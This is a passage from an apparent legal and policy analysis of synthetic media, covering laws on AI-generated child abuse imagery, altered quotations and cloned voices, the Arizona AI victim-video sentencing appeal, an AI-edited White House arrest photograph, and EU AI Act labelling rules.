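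Known abuse images made up about one in five million of the dataset's entries, although others may have gone unrecognised. Training-data attribution can rarely link one output of a large general model to particular pictures, so it would seldom satisfy a criminal court that the output depended on a real victim. However, the harm of circulation doesn't require that dependence, because it occurs when somebody copies the photographs into the training set. That harm is therefore a better reason to punish the person who knowingly copied them than a stranger who later types a prompt.

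The evidence is much stronger when somebody has fine-tuned a model on images of known victims, because an investigator can compare its outputs with those of the base model. Pfefferkorn cites some evidence that people who trade abuse images have done this, in some cases to make new images of existing victims. In 2024 she noted that federal law didn't appear to cover the models themselves, since a model file contains no images. She suggested a narrow offence of trafficking in such models, limited to people who know what the models were trained on.

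Ordinary photographs of children provide a weaker basis. A model that has learned what children look like from family snapshots, and what sexual acts look like from adult pornography, may be able to combine the two. Its outputs would then depend on real children, but nobody abused those children to take the snapshots, and circulating a snapshot doesn't repeat an abuse. Under Pfefferkorn's test, the only criteria are whether the output is obscene, whether it shows an identifiable child, and whether the training data included photographs of abuse. A picture of an invented child from this model would pass if it wasn't obscene. Parents may still have good reason to object to this use of their children's photographs, but their objection doesn't depend on what any one output shows.

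### Laws that go by appearance

England and Wales have used appearance as the test since 1994, when Parliament added "pseudo-photographs" to the Protection of Children Act 1978. A pseudo-photograph is an image, made by computer or otherwise, that appears to be a photograph. If the main impression is that the person shown is a child, the law treats the image as showing a child, even if some physical features are an adult's. Under that rule, a court could decide a case like Mecham's without asking whose body the picture showed. The image also needs only to be indecent, which is easier to prove than obscenity in the American sense.

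The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers drawings and other pictures that don't look like photographs. It bans possession of "prohibited images" of children, expressly including imaginary children. The image must be pornographic, show certain kinds of sexual content, and be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene. The maximum sentence is three years, compared with five for possessing an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph. Realism therefore affects the penalty, but neither offence requires a real child. According to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), UK law now also prohibits adapting AI models to produce abuse images and distributing such models, and developing one carries up to five years in prison.

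Japan's law is closer to the American position. On 27 January 2020 its Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had made computer graphics from old nude photographs of real girls. The Court held that child pornography must depict a real child, but that a computer-made picture can do so, even if the child grew up long before the picture was made. The lower courts had found that only three of the 34 pictures qualified. Because the source photographs were nude, the decision leaves open how the law treats a real child's face on a body that a model has invented.

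The table applies these rules to realistic sexual pictures of children that somebody has shared. The entries are inferences from the rules and rulings above.

| Law | 2. Child's photograph, altered to look nude | 3. New picture from a child's photograph | 4. Model knows the child's face | 5. Chance double | 6. Resembles nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US child pornography law, majority view | Covered | Covered | Covered | Unclear | Probably protected |
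| US child obscenity law | If obscene | If obscene | If obscene | If obscene | If obscene |
| England and Wales | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Japan | Unclear | Depends on the photograph | Unclear | Probably not covered | Not covered |

### The case for treating all such images alike

When prosecutors charged Anderegg, the Justice Department said that "CSAM generated by AI is still CSAM". The arguments for this position mostly concern the effects on real children when realistic fakes become common.

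AI-generated abuse images are becoming more common. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and has them removed, identified 6,310 in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). It also counted 3,440 AI videos for 2025, a rise of 26,362%, which implies only about 13 the year before (IWF, 2026, *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’*). The videos often included real, recognisable victims, so many of them would also be illegal under the majority American view of morphed images.

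According to the IWF's *Annual Report 2025*, only 491 of the 311,610 reports the IWF confirmed that year contained realistic AI material, or about one in 635. One report can contain many images, and the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* cautions that some creators generate large sets showing the same child, so the number of images doesn't equal the number of children.

American figures are easier to misread. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) receives the reports that US law requires from online companies. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* counts 21.3 million reports for 2025, of which 1.5 million had some connection with generative AI. But Amazon submitted 1.1 million of those, and they contained nothing that investigators could act on. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, says Amazon's reports from the first half of the year concerned known images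 of real victims, none of them AI-generated, which Amazon had found in training data by matching files against a database. Among the remaining reports, NCMEC lists more than 7,000 about users generating or possessing AI abuse images, and more than 30,000 about users who tried to generate them from an upload.

Images of invented children cause only part of the problem investigators face. NCMEC has said that even images showing no real child use up police time and make it harder to identify children who need help. Pfefferkorn adds that companies have a strong incentive to report anything suspicious, since they risk prosecution for missing a real image and almost nothing for reporting a fake. A ban on invented images wouldn't change that incentive. She suggests more money for NCMEC and for technology that can establish where an image came from, or exempting companies from reporting pictures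 they believe in good faith to be wholly virtual.

Offenders can also exploit the resemblance by making photographs of real abuse look computer-generated, or by claiming in court that they are. Prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a child is real. Pfefferkorn found that the claim had almost always failed, because courts expect defendants to offer some evidence that the particular images are artificial and don't require the government to rule out every other way of making them. If juries did begin to acquit, she argues, outlawing the fakes would amount to punishing people for something the government couldn't prove. Her evidence predates the most realistic current models, so the defence's success rate may have changed. But neither the government in *Anderegg* nor Lee's concurrence cited a case where it had led to an acquittal.

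The argument about demand is harder to settle. Invented images might replace some images of real abuse, or they might draw new people into the same market. Pfefferkorn cites a BBC investigation of a Japanese picture-sharing site where users who posted AI images also linked to photographs of real abuse or offered to supply them. This shows that the two kinds of material circulate together, but not that one increases demand for the other. In 2002 the Supreme Court left room for evidence of a stronger and more direct connection to abuse. A study that found such a connection would strengthen the case for a ban more than any further increase in realism would.

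## Altered quotations, copied recordings and imitated voices

American law applies opposite tests to altered words and copied sounds. A writer who changes somebody's quotation may not be liable if the meaning stays the same, even if few of the original words remain. A musician who copies two seconds of a recording may infringe copyright even if no listener can recognise the copied part. Imitating the whole recording without copying any of it does not infringe the copyright in that recording. Neither rule protects a person's voice itself, so courts and legislatures have developed a separate rule based on whether listeners recognise the speaker.

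### When a changed quotation becomes false

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991) set the test for quotations. The journalist Janet Malcolm had taped more than 40 hours of interviews with Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst who lost his job at the Sigmund Freud Archives after he turned against Freud's theories. Masson sued over six passages she had attributed to him in quotation marks, none of which matched the tapes. Malcolm said she had also taken notes of untaped conversations, but Masson denied this.

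Masson was a public figure, so he had to prove "actual malice", which in libel law means publishing a falsehood knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. The Court held that deliberately altering a quotation counts as knowing falsehood only if it causes "a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement". It rejected Masson's argument that any deliberate change beyond correcting grammar counts, because reporters routinely tidy up rambling speech and the justices could think of no way to separate tidying from other changes except by looking at the meaning. It also rejected the appeal court's more lenient rule, which protected any "rational interpretation" of what the speaker had said, because readers take quotation marks to mean that the words are the speaker's own.

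Five of the six passages failed this test badly enough for a jury to consider them. In one, Masson appeared to compare himself to an "intellectual gigolo", whereas on tape he said the Archives' leaders thought him "a private asset but a public liability". In the sixth, Malcolm quoted him as saying he changed his middle name because "it sounded better". On tape he said he "just liked it", and the Court considered the difference immaterial.

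Malcolm had altered another passage mainly by leaving words out. In her version, Kurt Eissler, the head of the Archives, urges Masson to keep quiet about his dismissal because that would be honourable, and Masson comments that Eissler "had the wrong man". In the taped version, Eissler also hints that silence might get Masson his job back, and Masson's comment comes after that hint. A reader of the article might conclude that Masson cared nothing for honour, when he may have meant that he would not keep quiet in exchange for his job.

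To illustrate the test, suppose a mayor who has never accepted money from developers tells a reporter, "I never took no money from developers."

- If the reporter prints "I never took any money from developers", the words have changed but the meaning hasn't, so the mayor has no claim.
- If the reporter prints "I took money from developers", nearly all the words are hers, but a denial has become a confession. This is a material change.
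- If the reporter invents "The developers paid for my house", there is no original sentence to compare it with. The mayor can still sue, because the reporter has attributed a damaging admission to her that she never made.

The reversed sentence therefore belongs in the same category as the invented one, although it shares far more words with the tidied one. In *Masson* the Court quoted a California ruling that the test of libel is "not quantitative", and that a single sentence in a much longer text can be enough for a libel claim.

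An invented quotation isn't always defamatory, since "I enjoy my work" would hardly damage the mayor's reputation. But it can be defamatory even if the facts in it are true. The Court gave the example of John Lennon's remark that the Beatles were more popular than Jesus. If a journalist had made it up, Lennon could have sued whether or not they were, because the damage would come from the belief that he had said it. The Court added that people find a damaging statement easier to believe when it seems to come from the person it damages. A cloned voice may strengthen that effect, since listeners seem to hear the person confess.

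The test also depends on what the publisher knew. If the reporter asks a chatbot to tidy the quotation, and neither the reporter nor an editor notices that the model has dropped "never", the mayor suffers the same damage as from a deliberate lie. But as a public figure, she would have to prove that somebody at the newspaper knew of the error or seriously doubted the quotation. Carelessness wouldn't be enough, though it usually is for a private person. Masson lost on this point. First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* records that the jury in a second trial found some of the statements false and one defamatory, but did not find the required recklessness.

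### A false impression from genuine words

The Court also observed in *Masson* that an exact quotation can distort a speaker's meaning when taken out of context. Donald Trump's lawsuit against the BBC concerns a distortion of this kind. A week before the 2024 presidential election, the BBC broadcast a documentary with a 12-second clip from the speech Trump gave on 6 January 2021, before his supporters stormed the Capitol. Inquisitr's *Judge lets Trump's $10 billion defamation claim against BBC proceed* (2026) reports that the clip joined remarks he made nearly 55 minutes apart. Viewers heard him say that he and the crowd would walk to the Capitol, and then that "we fight like hell". In the speech, he followed the first remark by saying that they would cheer on members of Congress.

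The splice made it seem that Trump was directly urging violence, according to ABC News' *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed* (2026). The BBC acknowledged the splice and apologised for it, and its head and its top news executive resigned, but it denies that it defamed Trump. On 10 November 2026, Judge Jeffrey Kuntz refused to dismiss the defamation claim. He found that Trump had plausibly alleged actual malice, but did not rule on whether the allegation is true. He dismissed a separate claim under Florida's law on unfair trade practices because the documentary was not commercial speech. Another judge has ordered Trump to answer the BBC's questions under oath by 11 December, though the court could extend that deadline.

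The apology is good evidence that the clip misled viewers, but it doesn't show that anyone at the BBC knew this before the broadcast. The BBC might also argue that the full speech would have left viewers with much the same impression, in which case the change was not material. Rutz and Bonavita (2026), in *Judge limits BBC from relitigating Jan. 6 in Trump lawsuit*, report that a July order lets the BBC investigate how people interpreted the speech, but not relitigate the riot. Evidence about interpretation matters because the *Masson* test compares the effect of the published version with that of an accurate one.

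The clip would count as almost entirely authentic by the kept-share measure, since Trump spoke every word in it. If the programme had used a cloned voice to speak the same two remarks in the same order, the effect on his reputation would probably have been similar, and a court would apply the same test.

### Copying sounds and imitating them

Copyright in a sound recording protects a particular recorded performance and is separate from the copyright in the song, which covers the melody and lyrics. Section 114(b) of the US Copyright Act limits the recording right to the "actual sounds" in the recording. The owner can stop others from duplicating, remixing or altering those sounds. The right does not extend to a new recording that "consists entirely of an independent fixation of other sounds", even if those sounds imitate the original. A band may therefore re-record a hit note for note without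 permission from the owner of the first recording, although it still needs a licence for the song.

American appeals courts disagree about how much of a sound recording someone must copy to infringe. In *Bridgeport Music v. Dimension Films* (2005), the Sixth Circuit considered a two-second guitar chord that the rap group N.W.A had taken from a Funkadelic recording, lowered in pitch and looped. The judges read the word "entirely" in section 114(b) to mean that a new recording with any copied sound in it needs a licence, however short the sample. The Ninth Circuit rejected that reading in *VMG Salsoul v. Ciccone* (2016), a case about a 0.23-second horn sound in Madonna's "Vogue". It held that copying is too trivial to infringe if an average listener would not recognise it.

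Congress wrote section 114(b) for human imitators, who have to listen to a recording and then perform the music themselves. AI tools can produce a close match without a performer. If someone asks a tool to remove the background noise from a recording, the tool may return a regenerated edit, whose melody, timing and vocal tone all depend on the original. The Act also covers copies that recapture the actual sounds "indirectly", so a court would probably not regard such an edit as independent. A new song in a singer's general style is much easier to defend. Section 114(b) provides no way to assess the many possible outputs between these two.

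Record companies have focused on copying during training. In June 2024, Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno and Udio, two services that generate songs from written prompts. They alleged that the services had copied recordings to train their models, and cited as evidence outputs that resembled songs such as Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode". Suno responded that its training was fair use, a defence that allows some unlicensed copying, and that section 114(b) permits new recordings in the style of old ones. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both services a month later. The settlements included licences for new AI music services but left both legal arguments undecided.

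A federal court in New York applied section 114(b) to cloned voices in *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025). Voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage had recorded scripts for anonymous customers on the freelance site Fiverr. They allege that the customers worked for Lovo, a company that sells synthetic speech, and that Lovo used the recordings to clone their voices and sold the clones under invented names. Judge Paul Oetken held that new speech in a cloned voice doesn't infringe the copyright in the recordings behind it, because it only imitates them. He allowed Sage to pursue a claim about the use of her actual recordings. He dismissed the claim about training because the actors had not explained it in enough detail, but let them try again.

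If Oetken is right, a voice actor can't use copyright in a recording to stop a clone from reading new scripts, even if the clone depends completely on that recording. Her copyright claim would have to rest on the earlier copying of the recording, and she may not own the copyright, since performers often sign it over to whoever pays for the session.

### Voices that listeners recognise

In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the Ninth Circuit protected the singer Bette Midler against an imitation that involved no copied sound. Ford's advertising agency wanted Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial. When she declined, the agency hired Ula Hedwig, one of her former backing singers, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. People who knew Midler thought they were hearing her. The agency had licensed the song, and section 114(b) permitted the imitation.

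A California statute prohibited the unauthorised commercial use of a person's voice, but the court held that it did not apply because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. The judges relied instead on common law, which courts develop case by case. They held that advertisers may not deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. This rule would not protect an unknown actor, and a singer who happened to sound like Midler would not break it.

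The actors in *Lovo* weren't famous, but they could sue under a New York statute that prohibits using a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Oetken allowed those claims to proceed, treating a digital clone as a use of the actor's voice. He read "voice" more broadly than the *Midler* court had read it in California's statute. The difference is reasonable, because Hedwig sang in her own voice, while a clone has only the voice it imitates. Tennessee removed the doubt in 2024 by defining "voice" to include any sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it contains the person's actual voice or a simulation.

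Congress is considering a similar national right. The U.S. Congress's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) defines a digital replica as a "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic electronic representation" that people can readily identify as an individual's voice or visual likeness, whether or not that individual is famous. The Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)*, a summary by the adult-industry group that won the 2002 Supreme Court case on virtual images, says the bill covers both content in which the person never appeared and real performances that somebody has materially altered. The bill therefore requires only recognisability for a wholly synthetic performance but also requires material change for an edited one, which would leave routine sound editing alone.

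The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by a unanimous voice vote on 18 June 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), and it went on the Senate calendar six days later. No full Senate vote had been reported by early December. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Words written for a dead man

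The right in the NO FAKES bill depends on permission, but a replica made with permission may still harm someone. In 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in Arizona, and a jury later convicted him of manslaughter. At Horcasitas's sentencing in 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video that combined real footage of her brother with an AI figure that had his face and voice. The figure said it was an AI recreation, then told Horcasitas, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives."

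*Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) reports that Wales wrote the words herself and intended them to influence the judge. According to Good Morning America, she told an Arizona television station that friends and family agreed the video truly represented how her brother would have thought. Judge Todd Lang responded, "I loved that AI," and called the forgiveness genuine. He imposed 10.5 years, although prosecutors had asked for nine and the defence for seven.

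The Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction on 30 September 2026 but ordered a new sentencing. The court accepted the genuine footage but found the synthetic part unreliable because it presented what Wales imagined as coming directly from her brother (Brown, 2026, *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*). The prosecution and the family had argued that the video was clearly credited to Wales and no different from other videos at sentencings, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). The prosecution also pointed out that the message was consistent with a statement Pelkey had written before his death.

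Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes the judges' objection that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between the family's beliefs and Pelkey's own voice. Because the figure called itself a true representation of him, the judges added, "No disclaimer could cure that error." The Supreme Court had been more willing to rely on disclosure in *Masson*, suggesting that readers might not take quotations literally in an acknowledged docudrama. Lang's reaction supports the stricter view, because he treated the forgiveness as Pelkey's even though he knew that AI had produced the speech.

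The court's finding that the video made the sentencing unfair to Horcasitas is easier to question. The figure had asked for mercy, if anything, and Lang remarked that he "didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence". The judges admitted that the record doesn't show exactly how the video affected the sentence, though they had no doubt that it played a role. Perhaps a sympathetic and forgiving victim made the killing seem worse. Lang might also have imposed the same sentence, or a longer one, without the video.

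Wales plans to read the same script in person at the new hearing, which Gault reports would be lawful. The judge will then hear the same words but know from the voice that they are Wales's. The case for excluding the video therefore doesn't depend on what the script contains or on any objection from Pelkey's family. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, the right to authorise a replica would pass to a person's heirs or executors under the NO FAKES bill. Pelkey's heirs could have approved the video, but they could not have consented on behalf of Horcasitas, whose sentence was at stake.

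### Six recordings of the mayor

The table adapts the six cases to sound, using the mayor's denial and a false confession. In each case, someone published the recording knowing how it was made, without naming the mayor or getting permission from her or from the owner of any source recording. The entries are inferences from the rules above.

| Recording | Defamation | Copyright in a source recording | NO FAKES bill |
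|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Her real denial, with background noise spliced out | No | Infringes | No |
| 2. Her real denial, with "never" cut out | Yes | Infringes | Unclear |
| 3. A confession in a voice cloned from a recording of her | Yes | Output probably doesn't infringe | Yes |
| 4. A confession from a model that already knows her voice | Yes | Output probably doesn't infringe | Yes |
| 5. A confession in an invented voice that resembles hers by chance | Depends on listeners and the publisher's knowledge | No | Unclear |
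| 6. A confession in a voice that resembles nobody's | No | No | No |

Material change is the right test for damage to the mayor's reputation, because it covers both the cut denial and the cloned confessions but not the cleaned-up recording. Copying is the right test for protecting the recording's owner, who may be a radio station rather than the mayor. It would protect the mayor poorly, since the harmless cleaned-up recording infringes and the cloned confessions probably don't.

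Recognisability best fits the mayor's interest in controlling her voice. If a company used a clone of her voice to read out bus timetables, nobody would think less of her and the company might not have to copy any recorded sound, but she would lose the power to decide how her voice is used. De Ruiter argues that people have a right to influence realistic portrayals of themselves, which supports a claim by the mayor, provided that she objects.

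None of these tests fully covers people who rely on a recording to learn what someone thought. The AI figure in Arizona was recognisably Pelkey, and its face and voice came from real material, so it would score well on both likeness and dependence, but its words came from his sister. A judge deciding how much weight to give a statement needs to know who chose the words, and a matching voice can't establish that.

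## Deception by small edits and by whole fabrications, and the labelling rules

While the laws on sexual images, quotations and voices mostly protect the person shown or heard, labelling rules protect the audience, because a picture can mislead viewers without wronging anyone it depicts. Experiments show that small edits can change what people remember, but little direct evidence shows whether altered records of real events mislead people more or less than complete inventions. The European Union has still had to decide when an edit makes a label necessary. Its test is whether the edit changes what the content means, however much of the original survives.

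### The altered arrest photograph

In January 2026, federal agents arrested the civil rights lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong over a protest at a church in St Paul, Minnesota, where a pastor was also a senior immigration official. On 22 January, the Homeland Security Secretary, Kristi Noem, posted a photograph of the arrest on X in which Levy Armstrong looked calm. Soon afterwards, the White House posted a version altered to show her face contorted in tears. Khaleej Times' *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (2026) reports that the White House did not disclose the change.

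The edit also darkened her skin, according to *Beware* (2026), a post by the digital rights group EFF. Futurism (2026) noted that everything else stayed the same, including her body position, the agent and the background. The Intercept (2026) reported that a Google system that looks for hidden watermarks initially flagged the image, which suggests that somebody made the change with AI. Whether the software replaced only her face or regenerated the whole picture, the result would have misled viewers in the same way.

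Most of what viewers could learn from the picture was true. Agents had arrested her, and anyone who looked up the story would have found it confirmed. Suppose a picture implies ten claims and a sceptical viewer checks three at random. The viewer has a 30% chance of finding a false claim if only one of the ten is false, but is certain to find one on the first check if all ten are.

A wholly synthetic picture can also rely on true facts, even though it contains no pixels from a real photograph. After the arrest, someone could have generated a completely new picture of Levy Armstrong weeping beside an agent, and news of the arrest would have made it believable too. An invented picture is easier to expose if the event it shows never happened.

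A small edit may be harder to suspect than a whole fabrication but easier to disprove, because the original may turn up. Noem had already published the real photograph, so newspapers could show the two versions side by side, with the same pose and background but a different face. Levy Armstrong released her own video of the arrest the next day, the Associated Press (2026) reported.

NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* quotes an official's response to the criticism: "The memes will continue." But people can only take a picture as a joke if they can tell it isn't real, and NOTUS describes this one as highly realistic, with no watermark or other sign of alteration. The caption was also misleading, and labelling the picture as AI-edited would not have corrected it. It accused Levy Armstrong of orchestrating "church riots", although a columnist for The Philadelphia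 Inquirer (2026) pointed out that there had been no riot.

### What people remember after seeing an edited picture

*Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) tested whether edited pictures change people's memories of the originals. Two hundred American adults looked through 24 photographs for two minutes and then played Pac-Man for two minutes. Each of four groups of 50 then saw a different second set of pictures. Finally, participants answered a question about each original, such as whether the bride had been smiling, with the relevant part of the picture hidden. They could agree, disagree or say they were unsure.

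The researchers had used AI to edit 12 of the 24 photographs. Some edits changed people, for example by giving a woman a different expression. Others added or removed objects, such as a military vehicle, or changed the surroundings. Two groups saw five-second AI videos made from the photographs. The table shows the average results for the 12 questions about details that the edits could change; the remaining answers were "unsure".

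| Second set of pictures | False memories | Correct memories |
|---|---|---|
| The original photographs again | 2.3 | 7.9 |
| AI videos made from the originals | 2.8 | 7.0 |
| AI-edited photographs | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| AI videos made from the edited photographs | 4.6 | 5.3 |

Compared with the first group, people who saw edited photographs had about 1.5 more false memories each, and people who saw videos of edited photographs had about twice as many. Both differences were statistically significant. Videos of unedited photographs had no clear effect on false memories, so most of the increase came from the false details. People who saw videos of edited photographs were also about 1.2 times as confident in their false memories as the first group was in its own. Edits to people produced the most errors. In the edited-video group, 45.3% of answers about them were false memories.

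This suggests that some people who saw both Noem's post and the White House version may later remember Levy Armstrong crying. Many others probably never saw the original, so the edit would have given them a false belief without altering any memory. The experiment didn't measure that effect, and it tested people only minutes after they had seen pictures that meant little to them.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues plausibly suggest that people may be wary of obvious fakes but miss slight changes to records of their own experiences, though no group in their experiment saw wholly invented pictures. Earlier studies show that people can also form false memories of wholly invented events. In the "Lost in the Mall" experiment, a quarter of participants came to remember an invented childhood episode of being lost in a shopping centre, and a larger replication found 35%. In another study, half the participants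 formed complete or partial false memories after three interviews that combined a fake childhood photograph with exercises in imagining the event. These rates can't be compared with the figures in the table, because repeated interviews put much more pressure on memory than one look at a picture.

Research on politics has mostly compared formats. The political scientists Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger presented invented scandals about politicians to more than 5,700 Americans. Deepfake videos convinced people no more often than text or audio about the same scandal. This is evidence that a sophisticated fake isn't necessarily more persuasive than a crude one, but it doesn't show whether an altered real recording is more persuasive than a wholly invented one.

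### What labels do to belief

Everyone in the memory experiment was told that the second set of pictures would be "filtered" versions of the first, and the pictures were labelled as enhanced, even for the group that saw the originals again. People who saw the edits still made more mistakes than that group, so a vague notice isn't enough to prevent mistakes. The experiment can't show whether the labels reduced the number of mistakes, because no group saw the edits without a label. A viewer who reads "AI-enhanced" knows that something is different but still has to work out which details to distrust.

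*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews other experiments, which found that warnings on disputed posts make people believe the posts less and less inclined to share them. The effects are modest and depend on the warning's wording and how much people trust its source. When only some posts carry warnings, people find the others more credible. This implied truth effect persists even after researchers explain to participants how they chose which posts to label.

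Labels can also change people's opinion of unchanged content. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, participants read human-written Airbnb profiles, some of them presented as AI-written. The AI label reduced trust only when participants believed the profiles were a mixture of human and AI writing. According to the review, studies of this kind usually show people only human-made items, so they measure the effect of the label but not the effect of how the item was made.

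Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, review research on AI labels. Some studies found that labels help people recognise AI content and resist misinformation. Others found that labels leave some of the harm in place, reduce belief in true claims that come with AI pictures, or increase belief in misleading AI content that has no label.

The choice between "edited" and "generated" could therefore affect what viewers believe. If the White House photograph had been labelled "AI-generated", some viewers might have concluded that the arrest never happened. "AI-edited" would have been more accurate, but viewers could still have wondered whether the edit affected her face or only the lighting. With a label such as "AI changed this person's expression", they would have known what to disregard.

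### Where the EU draws the line on editing

The EU's AI Act requires providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, to mark the systems' output in a machine-readable way. Deployers, which use AI for professional purposes, must visibly disclose deep fakes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, explain how much editing triggers each duty. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

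Two exemptions from the marking duty concern edits. One is for standard editing, which means making small changes to the readability, quality or format of existing content to prepare it for publication, without generating anything new. The other is for AI systems that don't substantially alter the material a user supplies or its meaning. Under the guidelines, it matters for both exemptions whether a change affects the content's "meaning, style or intent". The table gives some of the guidelines' examples.

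| No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|
| Slightly lightening or darkening a picture | Extreme lightening or darkening that changes the message |
| Removing red-eye or dust spots | Replacing a face or substantially modifying it |
| Blurring a face or deleting a background | Adding or removing a person or object so that the meaning changes |
| Turning a black-and-white picture into a colour one | Changing a person's skin colour or body shape |
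| Removing noise from a recording | Synthesising realistic speech in a particular person's voice |
| Correcting grammar or translating a text | Summarising a text, or rewriting it so that its style, structure and meaning change |

The altered arrest photograph would need a mark for two reasons, the changed face and the darkened skin. This test also partly answers Meding and Sorge's criticism of the exemption for minor edits. They compared two equally large edits, an added pistol and a slight change in brightness. Only the pistol would need a mark, because it changes what the picture shows.

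Some common edits are hard to classify under the guidelines, which require a mark on composites that change how people or events appear. Google's Best Take combines faces from several photographs, so a group portrait in which everybody smiles at once could need a mark, even though each smile is real. Removing a person from the background is also hard to classify, because the guidelines exempt deleting a background but not removing a person if that changes the meaning.

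The exemptions are also hard to apply to a chat-based tool that regenerates a whole photograph to brighten it. The first may not apply, because standard editing excludes generating new content. The second still could, if the new picture means the same as the old one. If the tool has also altered the woman's face by mistake, the picture may need a mark even though the user only asked for more light.

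### Deep fakes of people who don't exist

A visible label is necessary only for a deep fake, so some edited pictures need a machine-readable mark but no label. For example, a cartoon version of a photograph changes its style, but nobody is likely to mistake it for a camera image. The European Commission breaks the definition of a deep fake into four criteria, all of which the content must meet:

1. **Resemblance.** The content is highly similar to its subject, though not necessarily identical.
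2. **An existing subject.** It resembles something that exists, or that could plausibly exist or have existed.
3. **A listed kind of subject.** It depicts persons, objects, places, entities or events. "Entities" here means animals and other living things that aren't human.
4. **A false appearance.** It would wrongly appear to somebody to be authentic or truthful.

The second criterion is broader than its wording suggests. The guidelines count a realistic picture of someone who could plausibly exist as showing an "existing person", because such pictures can also deceive people. They exclude impossible subjects that can't mislead anyone, such as dragons or elephants driving cars. Realistic pictures of the chance double in case 5 and the invented woman in case 6 therefore both need labels.

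This reading fits the purpose of a label. A medicine advertisement in which an invented patient describes her recovery may mislead buyers as badly as a faked testimonial from a real woman. The reading fits the wording of the Act less well, since "existing" now excludes almost nothing except the impossible. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that legal scholars disagreed about the definition before the guidelines appeared, and that one argued then against limiting it to directly identifiable people or events. The Court of Justice could still adopt the narrower meaning.

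The fourth criterion distinguishes authenticity (where the content came from) from truthfulness (whether its message is correct). One of the Commission's examples of a deep fake is a realistic AI avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees on the past year's results. Even if the results are accurate and the chief executive approves every word, employees may wrongly think they are watching a recording of their boss. The criterion doesn't require intent to deceive, and deployers must consider everyone likely to see the content, including children and people who know little about AI.

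Small edits can fail to meet the fourth criterion for the same reason that they fall outside the marking duty. Removing a passer-by from the background of an advert will rarely change what people believe about the product. But substantial changes to the background of a news photograph that go beyond normal editorial practice may affect whether people believe what it shows. A real car in front of an AI-generated landscape isn't normally a deep fake, but a picture that makes a product look better than it is can be one.

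Work that is evidently artistic or satirical needs a less intrusive disclosure, which could appear in a film's credits. Calling a realistic arrest photograph a meme would probably not qualify it, because the satire has to be evident to the audience. The rules can also apply to organisations outside the EU that post deep fakes on the open internet. But they do not require labels on deep fakes made before August 2026, so the White House photograph is exempt.

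The duty has two larger gaps. It doesn't cover people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, which Rijsbosch and colleagues think could exempt many social media users. It also covers only AI, so the AI Act doesn't require a label when an editor splices a speech by hand, as in the misleading BBC clip of Donald Trump. Under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, very large platforms are supposed to deal with the risks from deceptive media, however it was made. Prominent labels are one suggested measure, but they aren't compulsory.

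### Separate icons for edited and generated content

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published in June, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. It offers three free icons: "AI generated" for content that AI produced entirely, "AI modified" for content that AI partly changed, and "AI" alone, which a company can combine with its own wording or a link to more information. Companies can use an equivalent label, but viewers must be able to notice it at first sight, without clicking. The Code also encourages companies to say what the AI changed, for example that it altered a face.

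The law firm Philip Lee gives two examples of modified content: an authentic photograph with a politician's face swapped in, and a photograph of an empty apartment to which AI has added furniture. It reserves "generated" for content with no human-created elements or human editorial control apart from the prompt. Neither category clearly fits a new picture that a model generates from a photograph of a woman, because AI produced every pixel but a human-made photograph supplied her face.

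The table covers realistic pictures that a company made after the duties began and published in the EU, in a setting where people would take them for photographs. The entries are inferences from the guidelines and the Code.

| Case | Machine-readable mark | Visible label | Icon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Brightened photograph | No | No | None |
| 2. Undressed photograph, face untouched | Yes | Yes | Modified |
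| 3. New picture generated from her photograph | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| 4. Picture from a model that knows her face | Yes | Yes | Generated |
| 5. Invented woman who resembles her by chance | Yes | Yes | Generated |
| 6. Invented woman who resembles nobody | Yes | Yes | Generated |

The need for a label doesn't depend on whether the image can be traced to the woman. Traceability may affect which icon the company uses, but only because of the source photograph. The European Commission stresses that a label doesn't make an unlawful deep fake lawful, so labelling the undressed photograph would not excuse publishing it without her consent.

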